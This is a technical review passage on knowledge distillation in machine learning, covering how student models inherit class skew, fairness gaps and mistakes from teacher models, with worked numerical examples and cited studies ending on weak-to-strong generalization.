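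The reproduction also suggests how a student learns a digit it never sees. When a 5 or an 8 looks a bit like a 3, the teacher gives 3 a slightly higher probability, and the student learns which strokes cause this. Its accuracy on 3s rose from about 43% after one pass through the data to about 92% after twenty. To correct the student's bias for 3, cybertronai raised it until the average probability for 3 matched the digit's share of the full training set, about 10.2%, rather than searching for the best test result. This method requires knowing how common the class is, but not which images belong to it.

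### Where skewed teachers come from

The class-average constraint also holds for a teacher trained on true labels, with the labels in place of a teacher's probabilities. If 900 of its training photographs show dogs and 100 show foxes, its probability for dog averages 0.9, which is correct for that set. Its errors are still larger on the rare class. The total probability it gives to dog on fox photographs must equal the total it gives to fox on dog photographs. Because there are a ninth as many fox photographs, the average error on each is nine times as large. If the teacher gives the wrong class an average of 0.02 on dogs, the average on foxes is 0.18. *On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses for Deep Neural Networks* uses the zero-gradient condition in this way to relate the probabilities of mistaking one class for another.

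This teacher then labels a transfer set of 500 dogs and 500 foxes. If its averages within each class carry over, it gives "dog" an average probability of 0.98 on the dogs and 0.18 on the foxes, or 0.58 overall. The teacher was balanced on its own training data but leans towards dogs on this set, and the student inherits the 0.58 average.

Some teachers lean towards certain classes even when the data are balanced, so rare classes can't be the whole explanation. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, can classify photographs "zero-shot", meaning without training on labelled examples of the task. It compares the image with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match.

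In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran CLIP on the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. (A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as a training label, so it is usually a hard label from the teacher.) CLIP assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as belonged there. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the skew to similarity between classes. They averaged CLIP's internal representations of the images in each class and measured how close each average was to those of other classes. The ten classes that CLIP predicted least often tended to have very close neighbours, while the ten it predicted most often did not.

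The wording of the class descriptions may also contribute. *PCoreSet* (Kang, Lee et al., 2025) traces CLIP's skew to its training data and its prompts. In that paper's setup, CLIP's logits are similarity scores divided by 0.01. If one class's description were 0.01 more similar to every image, the effect would be the same as adding 1 to that class's bias parameter.

Kang and colleagues found skewed predictions on datasets with equal numbers of images per class. They also found that CLIP's probabilities cluster in a few regions instead of covering all the possible combinations. They prove that a student inherits these clusters if it comes close to its training target on every input. When the student learns only from the teacher (α = 1), its cluster centres are the teacher's. This almost restates the assumption, since a student that closely matches its teacher will make similar predictions.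 Their experiment is more informative, although it gave the true-label loss and the teacher loss equal weight (α = 0.5). They grouped the teacher's predictions into clusters and adjusted the centres for the true labels. The distilled student's predictions were closer to these adjusted centres than the predictions of a student trained on labels alone.

A skewed teacher can still be very useful. A student trained only on the labels of about eight randomly chosen ImageNet images per class reached 33.4% accuracy. Adding CLIP's soft labels for those images and for the unlabelled rest of a pool of about 100,000 raised this to 60.7%. Kang and colleagues therefore build on the clusters in their method, PCoreSet, which selects images for people to label. It picks the images on which the student's probabilities differ most from those on any image already labelled. It beat random selection by about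 half a point on ImageNet and by 1.1 points on average across ten other datasets.

The skew can grow when a model trains on its own predictions. FixMatch, which Wang and colleagues studied, starts with a few true labels, has the model label the other images, and keeps its most confident labels. The model then trains on heavily altered copies of those images, and the process repeats with its new predictions. On CIFAR-10, a balanced set of small photographs in ten classes, the labels became skewed early and stayed that way. The model often mistook ships for planes. A fixed teacher's soft labels keep the student's average prediction steady, but in FixMatch each round of hard labels can enlarge a small skew, which then affects the next round. Raising the confidence threshold isn't a safe remedy, because doing so made CLIP's labels more accurate but could also make them more skewed.

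### Correcting the logits

Wang and colleagues correct the skew before choosing the label. They keep a running average p̄ₖ of the model's probability for each class and subtract its logarithm from the logit:

corrected zₖ = zₖ − λ ln p̄ₖ

λ sets the strength of the correction. In the fox example, the average probabilities are 0.62 for dog and 0.38 for fox, so λ = 1 lowers the log-odds of dog over fox by 0.49. The probability of dog for the unclear photographs drops from 0.60 to 0.48, which changes their label to fox and reduces the number of mistakes from 300 to 100. With λ = 0.5, the probability drops only to 0.54 and no label changes.

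The full method, DebiasPL, also changes the student's loss to require a larger margin for classes the model rarely predicts. Most of the benefit seems to come from the logit correction. On CIFAR-10 with four labelled images per class, the correction raised FixMatch's accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%, and the margin added another 1.3 points.

The ImageNet experiment is the most relevant to a student without true labels, because CLIP supplied all the starting labels and training used no human labels. CLIP was 59.6% accurate, a student trained on its labels with ordinary FixMatch reached 55.7%, and one trained with DebiasPL reached 68.3%. This shows that a student can end up several points below or above the same teacher depending on how the developer handles the skew, though the comparison doesn't separate the effects of DebiasPL's two parts.

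How the skew is measured also matters. Kang and colleagues corrected CLIP's logits before distillation, using either its average probabilities or the share of images for which each class ranked first. Across eight datasets, correcting with the average probabilities changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.9 points, while correcting with the top-class shares lowered it by 2.8 to 11.2 points. This is probably because choosing the top class exaggerates the skew, so the correction overshoots. In the fox example, the shares are 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for fox, and correcting for them lowers the average probability for dog to 0.39, below the true 0.5. A real dog that the teacher had scored at 0.75 for dog would then be labelled a fox.

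Subtracting the full logarithm pushes the predictions towards equal use of every class, which is wrong if the classes really are unequal. If a teacher averages 0.8 on dog, it may be biased towards dogs, or 80% of the photographs may show dogs, and we can't tell which from its outputs alone. Wang and colleagues tested DebiasPL on deliberately uneven data, with labelled images in which the most common class was 200 times as frequent as the rarest. It raised FixMatch's accuracy from 62.3% to 71.4% when the unlabelled images were equally uneven, and from 72.1% to 83.5% when they were balanced. But CIFAR-10's standard test set has equal classes, so pushing predictions towards equality helps accuracy there. The same correction could reduce accuracy for a developer whose users mostly photograph dogs.

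## Which classes lose accuracy after distillation?

Distillation can raise a student's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy on particular classes. Researchers find these classes by comparing the distilled student with the fine-tuned model class by class. Lukasik and colleagues did this in 2021 and knew of no earlier systematic study. Their experiments on small photographs used pure distillation, but their main ImageNet experiments also included true labels in the loss, so those results are weaker evidence of the teacher's effect alone.

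### Gains on average, losses at the bottom

On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues used ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, as both teacher and student. This setup, called self-distillation, rules out a difference in size as the cause of any change in accuracy. The distilled student was 0.42 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model on average, but 2.60 points less accurate on its ten worst classes and still less accurate when averaged over its 40 worst.

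ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so 2.60 points across ten classes comes to 13 images. The measure also ranks each model's classes separately, so the ten worst classes of the distilled student may not be the ten worst of the fine-tuned model. The result is more convincing because the ten worst classes lost accuracy in all six combinations of teacher and student, with 18, 34 or 50 layers. The losses ranged from 0.43 to 3.80 points and had no clear relation to the difference in size between teacher and student. The exact losses are uncertain, since ResNet-50 self-distillation lost 0.43 points with a teacher whose training stopped early and 1.62 points with a fully trained one.

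The teacher weight in these ImageNet experiments was only 0.2, so the true labels had 80% of the weight. Even this small teacher weight was apparently enough to hurt the hardest classes, but the experiments don't show how much pure distillation would have hurt them.

For CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, the students learned only from the teacher's outputs. Lukasik and colleagues also made "long-tailed" versions of both datasets by removing training images until the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the self-distilled student, starting with the dataset where accuracy on the hardest classes was highest.

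| Dataset | True labels in the loss? | Change in average accuracy | Hardest classes, fine-tuned | Hardest classes, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | +0.55 | 85.97% (worst class) | 86.87% |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | No | +1.92 | 60.33% (worst class) | 64.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | +1.93 | 52.12% (ten worst) | 54.65% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Yes | −0.03 | 23.64% (ten worst) | 22.02% |
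| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | No | +2.17 | 2.33% (ten worst) | 0.87% |

Pure distillation therefore doesn't always harm the hardest classes. On the full CIFAR-100, the worst class gained 3.33 points. Rarity alone doesn't predict harm either, since the worst class in long-tailed CIFAR-10 gained 4.40 points. But the rarest class in that dataset had 50 training images, while the rarest in long-tailed CIFAR-100 had five.

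In the table, the hardest classes gained accuracy from distillation when the fine-tuned model already got at least half of their images right, and lost accuracy when it got less than a quarter right. Perhaps distillation averages out random errors on classes the teacher has mostly learned, but has few correct predictions to draw on for classes the teacher has hardly learned. Five results are too few to locate a threshold, and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes naturally vary in size, is a partial exception. Accuracy on its 20 worst classes was 5% with or without distillation.

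Long-tailed CIFAR-100 is the clearest case of harm, because the training loss contained no true labels. The test set has 100 images per class, so the student went from about 23 correct answers on its ten worst classes to about nine, a drop of 1.46 percentage points. (One table in the paper reports this drop for the single worst class, but both models scored 0% on that class.) Accuracy on the ten rarest classes, which are the same for both models, fell by about two points.

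Lukasik and colleagues then used the distilled student to teach another student, and repeated the process. In this run, the fine-tuned model scored 3.00% on its ten worst classes, the first distilled student scored 0.90%, and the second and third scored zero. But the third student's average accuracy was 44.80%, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 44.16%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have seen a small improvement.

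### Confident mistakes on unseen images

The researchers measured the teacher's margin on long-tailed CIFAR-100 to find out why some classes lose accuracy. The margin is the probability the teacher gives the true class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. If the teacher gives a photograph of a fox 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for fox, the margin is −0.5. A negative margin means the teacher's answer is wrong, and a large negative margin means the teacher is confident in that wrong answer.

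When the 100 classes were sorted by the teacher's accuracy and divided into ten groups, the average margin was negative in five groups, and in those the student was generally less accurate than the teacher. The student's cross-entropy against the true label was higher than the teacher's in all ten groups, which means it was less confident in the right answer even in the groups where it was more accurate.

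These margins come from test images, which neither model saw in training. A large teacher gets most of its own training images right, and the student trained on the same images, so the teacher's top class was usually correct during distillation. The student therefore can't have learned many of the test mistakes one by one. More likely, matching the teacher on the training images made the student respond like the teacher to new ones. On training images of rare classes, the student also tended to give the correct class a lower probability than the teacher did.

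In the 2022 journal version, Lukasik and colleagues add a proof that distillation can harm underrepresented subgroups in certain regression settings. A simple example using ridge regression, which penalises large slopes, shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature matters only for a group that makes up 90% of the data, and a second matters only for the other 10%. Each feature has a true slope of 1 and a variance of 1 within its own group, and is zero outside it. The learned slope for each feature is then v/(v + λ), where v is its group's share of the data and λ is the penalty.

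With λ = 0.25, the teacher learns a slope of 0.78 for the common group and 0.29 for the rare one. A student with the same penalty shrinks these slopes to 0.61 and 0.08, so the rare group's effect almost disappears while most of the common group's remains. Both groups lose accuracy here because the example has no noise. With noisy data, the extra shrinkage can remove noise, so the average error may fall even though the rare group's error rises.

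### High and low earners in census data

Distillation can also affect groups other than classes unevenly. Lukasik and colleagues also used about 48,000 census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which 24% did. The teacher was a forest of 500 decision trees, and the student was a single tree. The teacher weight was 0.9, so true labels had a small weight in the loss.

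Distillation lowered the student's accuracy on low earners by 1.2 points and raised its accuracy on high earners by 7.4 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' accuracies, rose from 76.2% to 79.3%. Ordinary accuracy rose by only about 0.9 points because low earners are much more common.

The paper's main text reports accuracy losses of 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 for Black women, but each figure covers only one income class. The 5.94-point loss is for low-earning men in the dataset's "Asian-Pac-Islander" category, and high-earning men in that category gained 19.6 points. The student was predicting high income more often for these men, which raised its accuracy on high earners and lowered it on low earners. Black women are a clearer example of a group that distillation harmed, because accuracy fell by 2.38 points for high earners and 0.14 points for low earners.

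Some of these groups are very small. Accuracy for high-earning women in the "Amer-Indian-Eskimo" category fell by 66.7 points, which could mean that the group had only three people and the student misclassified two whom the teacher had classified correctly.

### Testing every class

Training the same network twice from different random weights also changes its accuracy on individual classes. To separate this variation from the effect of distillation, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained five teachers, five fine-tuned models and five distilled students for each setting. The students' training gave 80% of the weight to the teacher's outputs and 20% to the true labels.

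The study divided each class's accuracy by the model's overall accuracy. A class with 35% accuracy in a model with 70% overall has a ratio of 0.5. If distillation raises these figures to 36% and 72%, the ratio stays at 0.5 because both rose by the same proportion. If the class stays at 35% while overall accuracy rises to 72%, the ratio falls to 0.486.

Welch's t-test then compares the five ratios from one kind of model with the five from another. It divides the difference between the two averages by √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5), where s₁ and s₂ measure how much the ratios vary within each group. A class counts as affected if a difference at least that large would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time. The table shows how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are affected. ViT-Base is a larger image model and TinyViT a smaller one, and both differ in design from the ResNets.

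| Teacher and student | Temperature | Different from the fine-tuned model | Different from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 2 | 77 | 314 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 10 | 408 | 86 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 40 | 223 | 238 |
| ViT-Base, TinyViT | 2 | 83 | 397 |
| ViT-Base, TinyViT | 10 | 426 | 78 |
| ViT-Base, TinyViT | 40 | 276 | 244 |

At T = 2, the student's pattern of strong and weak classes resembles the fine-tuned model's, while at T = 10 it resembles the teacher's. At T = 40, the teacher's probabilities are so close to equal that they carry little information, and the student's pattern becomes more like the fine-tuned model's again.

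Even if distillation had no effect, about 50 of the 1,000 tests would come out positive by chance, and the paper mentions no correction for this. Counts of 77 to 86 are only slightly above chance, while 408 and 426 are far above it. On CIFAR-100 at T = 2, four or five of the 100 classes differed from the fine-tuned model, about as many as chance alone would produce. On CIFAR-10 and a collection of house-number photographs, no setting affected more than one class in ten.

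An affected class hasn't necessarily lost accuracy, because its accuracy may have risen faster or more slowly than the average. The test also counts some changes that most people would consider even-handed. ResNet-18's overall accuracy rose from 68.64% to 70.83% at T = 10, which removed about 7% of its errors. If every class had lost 7% of its errors, a class at 30% accuracy would have risen to about 35%, while a class at 95% would have barely changed, so their ratios would have moved in opposite directions. The counts therefore measure how much distillation changes a student's relative accuracy across classes, and the number of classes that became less accurate could be much smaller.

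### When the teacher is fairer than the student

If a student inherits its teacher's strengths and weaknesses, a fairer teacher should produce a fairer student. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou tested this with classifiers, including ones that detect smiles in celebrity photographs and toxic posts on social media. Their main experiments again used a teacher weight of 0.8.

They used two measures of unfairness between groups of people. The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a smile. The equalised odds difference is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in how often the model recognises real smiles and the other in how often it predicts a smile that isn't there. Zero is the best score on both.

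In smile detection, the equalised odds difference between younger and older people was 6.11 points for the fine-tuned model and 4.69 for the teacher. Distillation at temperature T = 1 hardly changed the fine-tuned model's figure. At T = 10 the student's difference was 4.98, about 80% of the way from the fine-tuned model's figure to the teacher's, but at T = 40 it rose to 6.05. In toxic post detection, the difference between posts that mentioned race and posts that didn't was 6.41 points for the fine-tuned model, 1.13 for the teacher and 2.99 for the student at T = 9.

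The paper also reports that students can become fairer than their teachers at high temperatures, but some of the evidence is weak. In a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, the teacher classified every image correctly and still had a demographic parity difference of 3.64 across colours, because some shapes were more common in some colours. The student had a lower difference, 3.10, but got about 7% of the images wrong. Equalised odds doesn't penalise a perfect classifier for uneven data like this, and on that measure the student was fairer than its teacher in only one of the six comparisons for which the paper prints figures. That was for gender in the toxic posts, where the difference was 1.28 for the student at T = 9 and 1.63 for the teacher.

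Giving the teacher more weight may also help. In *Fairness Without Demographics Through Knowledge Distillation*, Chai, Jang and Wang (2022) used soft labels to reduce unfairness when the training data don't record which group a person belongs to. Fairness between groups improved on three datasets with a relatively small loss of accuracy. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou cite the paper as finding that a higher teacher weight increased fairness.

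However, Chai and colleagues use an unusual teacher in that method, one that has overfitted its training data. It gets nearly all its training labels right, so a student trained on the same examples learns few wrong labels from it. They analyse the method as a way of reweighting examples by error, which could direct more of the training towards people whom an ordinary model classifies badly. A teacher that labels new data for a student, by contrast, will make mistakes on that data.

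Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, tested the opposite case, in which the teacher is less fair than the student. The models classified gender from photographs of faces from seven racial groups. The teacher trained on 24,000 faces, 4,000 from each of six groups and none from the seventh, which they call Race 3. The student had the same architecture but trained on only 3,850 faces, including 2,000 from Race 3. The researchers chose this mixture because a student trained on it without a teacher was about equally accurate for every group.

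The teacher was more accurate than the student on average but did relatively poorly on Race 3. Distillation improved the student's overall accuracy, but Race 3 gained less than the other groups, so the student became less fair without losing accuracy on Race 3. It inherited the teacher's weakness on Race 3 even though the loss included true labels and more than half of the student's training images showed Race 3. The results are averages of two training runs and appear only in a chart, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

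### Inheriting a weakness and amplifying it

A distilled student may be less accurate on a class because it inherited the teacher's weakness on that class, or because distillation made that weakness worse. Telling which happened requires comparing the accuracy of the teacher, the fine-tuned model and the distilled student on that class.

Suppose the fine-tuned model gets 60% of foxes right and the teacher gets 40%. A distilled student at 50% has inherited half of the teacher's weakness, and one at 40% has inherited all of it. A student at 30% has amplified the weakness, because it is worse than both other models.

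The ImageNet counts from Mohammadshahi and Ioannou look like inheritance, since few classes differed in accuracy between teacher and student at T = 10. The race experiment also looks like inheritance, although the teacher's weakness there only reduced the student's gain. Long-tailed CIFAR-100 looks like amplification. The teacher and the fine-tuned model were both ResNet-56 networks trained on true labels, so they should have had roughly the same accuracy on the hardest classes. The distilled student was well below that accuracy, and repeated distillation reduced it to zero.

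Amplification is compatible with the class-average constraint, which makes the student's average probability for each class equal the teacher's on the transfer set. The student can keep the same average but put the probability on the wrong images. For example, suppose the transfer set has five foxes and 495 dogs, and the teacher gives fox a probability of 0.8 on each fox and 0.002 on each dog, for an average of about 0.01. A student that gives fox 0.4 on each fox and 0.006 on each dog has almost the same average, but it classifies all five foxes as dogs.

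A small student is more likely to amplify its teacher's class biases if it can't represent the details that distinguish a rare class from a common one. Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, cite studies in which distillation from a complex teacher into a simple student widened the accuracy gap for underrepresented subgroups. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports a related result: when teachers had been trained to avoid misleading patterns in their data, students of similar size learned to do so effectively. The self-distillation results suggest that amplification can happen without a smaller student, though a smaller student may make it worse.

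Recent applied work often compares the student only with its teacher, which leaves it unclear whether a loss comes from distillation or from the student's smaller size. A fine-tuned model of the same size would help to separate the two. *AgriKD* (2026), for example, distilled a compact model for recognising leaf diseases. On potato leaves, the student was 0.41 points less accurate than the teacher, but its macro F1 score, which gives every class equal weight, was 1.03 points lower. *AgriKD* links the difference to rare or difficult classes. On tomato and Burmese grape leaves, the student beat its teacher on both measures.

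*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that such losses are well documented but that researchers do not routinely report them. It recommends that researchers identify which of the teacher's abilities matter for the intended use and measure whether the student keeps them.

Measuring accuracy on rare classes can require a much larger test set. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026) trained small models to grade eye disease from images. In repeated runs with one teacher, all six students agreed more closely with the true grades than the best of three models trained without distillation. But only 17 of the 366 test images showed severe disease, so one image changes the accuracy for that grade by almost six percentage points.

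## How many of the teacher's mistakes does a student copy?

Two classifiers make many of the same mistakes even when neither has learned from the other, because some inputs are hard for any model. If a fox in a blurred photograph looks like a dog, most classifiers will get it wrong. Counting all the mistakes a student shares with its teacher therefore overstates the copying. The fine-tuned model can serve as a control. If the distilled student shares more mistakes with the teacher than the fine-tuned model does, only the excess is evidence of copying.

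### Shared mistakes on particle jets

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) makes this comparison on a problem from particle physics. A jet is a narrow spray of particles in a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. A tagger classifies each jet as either coming from a top quark or being background, which comes from a lighter quark or a gluon. The researchers distilled six teachers into five students, each with about a tenth as many parameters as most of the teachers. They used a temperature of T = 2 and a teacher weight of 0.7 throughout, so true labels made up 30% of the loss.

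The mistakes counted were background jets that a tagger accepted as top jets. Each tagger had its own threshold, set so that it accepted exactly half of the real top jets. If a tagger scores every jet too high, its threshold rises to match and the same jets pass. The counts therefore exclude any general bias towards one class and show only mistakes about particular jets.

In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the control did. The table averages the study's counts over the five students, with the weakest teacher first.

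| Teacher | Mistakes where the teacher is right: control | Distilled | Mistakes where the teacher is wrong: control | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParT | 170 | 85 | 330 | 373 |
| MIParT | 175 | 71 | 324 | 354 |
| L-GATr | 224 | 85 | 275 | 299 |
| L-GATr-slim | 232 | 92 | 267 | 286 |
| OmniLearned-S | 256 | 107 | 244 | 265 |
| ParT, pretrained | 285 | 122 | 214 | 235 |

The control shares many mistakes with teachers it never learned from. Of the roughly 200,000 background jets in the test set, the pretrained ParT wrongly accepts about 310 and the average control about 500. They share 214 of these mistakes, whereas they would share about one if their mistakes were unrelated. The control therefore repeats roughly 69% of this teacher's mistakes, and distillation raises the share to about 76%. For the weakest teacher, the share rises from about 65% to 73%. Most of the mistakes a distilled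 student shares with its teacher are ones it would probably have made without distillation.

The extra mistakes seem to come from the student's own teacher. Agarwal and colleagues looked at background jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if it had learned from the teacher that accepted it. The two versions of the student differ only in their teacher, so general competence can't explain this.

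Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added. Averaged over the 30 pairs, the student made 130 fewer mistakes on jets that the teacher classified correctly and 26 more on jets that the teacher got wrong. Removals exceeded additions in every pair, but the balance depended on the teacher. The pretrained ParT removed about eight mistakes for each one it added, and the weakest teacher only two. (These are net figures. A student may have corrected some of its teacher's mistakes while picking up others.)

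Distillation hurt the student on the top jets where the teacher did worst. The researchers sorted the real top jets by the probability the teacher assigned to the correct answer and divided them into ten equal groups. In the lowest group, the teacher mistook about half of the jets for background. The control did better than the teacher there, and distillation pulled the student's probabilities down towards the teacher's. Part of the control's advantage over the teacher is a selection effect, because almost any other model would look better on a group made up of the teacher's worst answers. But selection doesn't explain why the distilled student did worse than the control.

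These counts probably understate how many mistakes a student copies in pure distillation, because the loss here included true labels. That part of the loss penalized every copied mistake on the training jets, and the researchers also used labels to choose which version of each student to keep. They didn't train any students without true labels.

A student can also be too small to copy much from its teacher. A plain transformer with about 1,200 parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it, and its accuracy didn't improve either.

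### Why the copy is incomplete

Stanton and colleagues used pure distillation, and in their simplest experiment the student copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes. They trained a small teacher network on only 200 handwritten digits, to an accuracy of about 85%, and distilled it into an identical network using the full MNIST training set and several hundred thousand additional images. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of the test digits. The teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, so the student must have repeated at least 14 of every 15 mistakes.

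Larger networks matched their teachers much less closely. When the researchers distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of test images, even after they added artificial images to the transfer set.

For a task with two classes, the number of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeated can be calculated exactly from the two models' accuracies and how often they agree, because whenever they disagree, one of them is right. In a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a single teacher was wrong on 20.64% of the reviews and its student on 19.65%, and they disagreed on 13.51%. The student therefore corrected the teacher on 7.25% of the reviews and made new mistakes on 6.26%. Both were wrong on 13.39%, so the student repeated 65% of the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks,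 whose predictions are averaged, it made fewer mistakes and the student repeated 77% of them.

With more than two classes, both models can be wrong but choose different classes, so their accuracy and agreement give only a range for the share of mistakes copied. On ImageNet, a single teacher was 74.8% accurate, its student was 75.3% accurate, and they agreed on 85.5% of images. The student therefore chose the same wrong class for between 42% and 70% of the images the teacher got wrong.

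These percentages include mistakes that the student would have made anyway. As a control on CIFAR-100, Stanton and colleagues distilled students from a second, independent teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own student did.

A student with the same design as its teacher could reproduce it exactly by having the same weights, but it doesn't, so size isn't the main reason for the gap. In experiments with ensembles as teachers, doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points. A lack of data explains part of the gap, because students trained on more varied images usually agreed somewhat more with the teacher on new ones. But students often failed to match the teacher even on their training images. In one case, when those images were heavily altered, agreement on them fell to about 60%.

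The main obstacle to copying the teacher exactly appears to be the training itself. Stanton and colleagues distilled a small network, ResNet-20, into a student with the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. The two agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, training still settled on a different and worse solution. With 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

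Copying the teacher less closely improves a student's accuracy only in some cases. When the teacher was a single ResNet-56, a student trained on a small transfer set was more accurate than its teacher. As images were added to the set, the student matched the teacher more closely and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was much more accurate than the student, closer matching slightly improved the student's accuracy.

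The transfer set also affects which mistakes a student can copy. In another experiment, the researchers trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and compared students distilled on that half with students distilled on the other. Students distilled on the half the teacher hadn't seen agreed with it more but were less accurate. A likely reason is that the teacher made few mistakes on the images it had trained on.

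### How students exaggerate the teacher's confidence

Some differences between student and teacher follow a pattern. In most of the image and text experiments in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels. When the teacher gave its top class a low probability, the student often gave that class an even lower one. In most of the text experiments, the student was also more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident.

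This could make a student less likely to copy the teacher's low-confidence mistakes than its high-confidence ones. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a fox probabilities of 0.42 for dog, 0.40 for fox and 0.18 for cat. A student that gives dog a slightly lower probability may rank fox first. If the teacher gives dog 0.98, a small change leaves dog first. The experiments compared probabilities and didn't count how many of the teacher's mistakes the student avoided, so this is a plausible inference.

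In one experiment, researchers gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images a random wrong label and trained a ResNet-56 teacher on the result. The teacher learned nearly all of the labels, including the wrong ones, but was less confident about the wrong ones. A student with the same architecture, trained only on the teacher's outputs, was even less confident about them. On test images, the student was 72.7% accurate and the teacher 69.8%. A smaller student, ResNet-20, reached 69.2% with distillation, compared with 64.9% when trained directly on the faulty labels. The student could average out these errors because they were random.

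The paper explains the exaggeration by the order in which gradient descent learns. In linear regression, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first. After training for time t, a model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of a pattern with strength λ. A student starts from what the teacher has learned, so the fractions multiply:

student's fraction = (1 − exp(−λt)) × (1 − exp(−λT′))

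Here t is the student's training time and T′ is the teacher's. If both equal 3, the teacher learns 95% of a pattern with strength 1 and 26% of a pattern with strength 0.1. The student learns 90% of the first and only 7% of the second. Random wrong labels have no consistent pattern, so they mostly affect the weak directions in the data, which the student barely learns. A genuine but weak signal would shrink in the same way, as the rare group's did in the ridge regression example.

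The proof covers only linear regression. The researchers saw the same tendency in small neural networks, but they found no clear pattern in confidence in four text experiments where the teacher and student differed in size.

Exaggeration does not always improve accuracy, either. On a task of recognising duplicate questions, a small language model scored 83.5%, but a student with the same architecture distilled from it scored 82.5%. The teacher had classified only 85% of the training examples correctly. The researchers suspected that exaggeration helps only if the teacher gets most of the transfer set right, and they tested this on CIFAR-100. Distillation helped when the teacher had learned all the training images but hurt when it had learned only half of them.

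### When a teacher that is usually wrong teaches well

A teacher that is wrong on most of the transfer set can still train an accurate student. In *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2023) deliberately built such teachers, which they call "skillful but bad teachers".

| Dataset | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy of a model trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
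| CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 88.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.1% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.9% | 68.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 72.1% | 78.1% |

Accuracy measures only whether the teacher's top class is correct, but these teachers' lower-ranked classes still carried useful information. Their training combined an ordinary true-label loss with three other terms. The first penalised the teacher for ranking the true class first, the second pushed the true class back up if it fell out of the top few, and the third raised the probabilities of randomly chosen wrong classes. As a result, the true class usually stayed near the top with a probability of about 0.2, while the wrong classes above it kept changing.

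Suppose a teacher with ten classes assigns every fox photograph a probability of 0.20 for fox, 0.25 for each of three wrong classes chosen at random for each photograph, and 0.05 split among the other six. Its accuracy on foxes is zero because three wrong classes always rank above fox. But over many photographs, each wrong class averages only 0.8/9 = 0.089, while fox averages 0.20. A student that gives similar photographs similar probabilities will therefore rank fox first every time. If the three wrong classes were always dog, cat and wolf, each would average 0.25, and the student would never answer "fox".

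Yuan and colleagues measure these two conditions separately. The unreliability degree is the probability that the true class is missing from the teacher's top k classes. The ambiguity degree is the frequency of the wrong class that appears most often among them. They prove that, under certain conditions, a student with enough data can learn the correct classifier if the two degrees add up to less than one. This requirement doesn't include the teacher's accuracy.

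A second experiment suggests that ambiguity does more damage. The researchers replaced the teacher with a rule that gave each CIFAR-10 image a set of candidate classes. The student was 91.9% accurate when the true class was missing from half of the sets and each wrong class appeared in a tenth. Accuracy fell to 85.1% when the true class was missing from a tenth of the sets and each wrong class appeared in half. A wrong class that appears in half of the sets is easier to confuse with the true class, whereas the true class can be missing quite often and still appear more often than any wrong class.

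A developer shouldn't expect the same from an ordinary teacher with 25% accuracy. The researchers needed the true label of every training image to build these teachers, so the true labels still reached the student indirectly. They also made the wrong classes as random as they could, while an ordinary teacher tends to confuse the same classes repeatedly. After each epoch, they updated the soft labels with the student's own predictions, which may have helped it settle on the most consistent class. The results show that accuracy alone is a poor measure of a teacher, but they don't show how often a naturally inaccurate one would work.

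### Which mistakes a stronger student filters out

In 2023, Burns and colleagues asked whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They called it weak-to-strong generalization when the student did better than its supervisor. The question matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered, compares the student with the same model trained on true labels:

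(teacher's error − student's error) / (teacher's error − error with true labels)

Suppose the teacher's error is 40%, the student's is 25%, and the error with true labels is 20%. The student has recovered 75% of the gap between 40% and 20%, compared with 0% for a student that copied every mistake.

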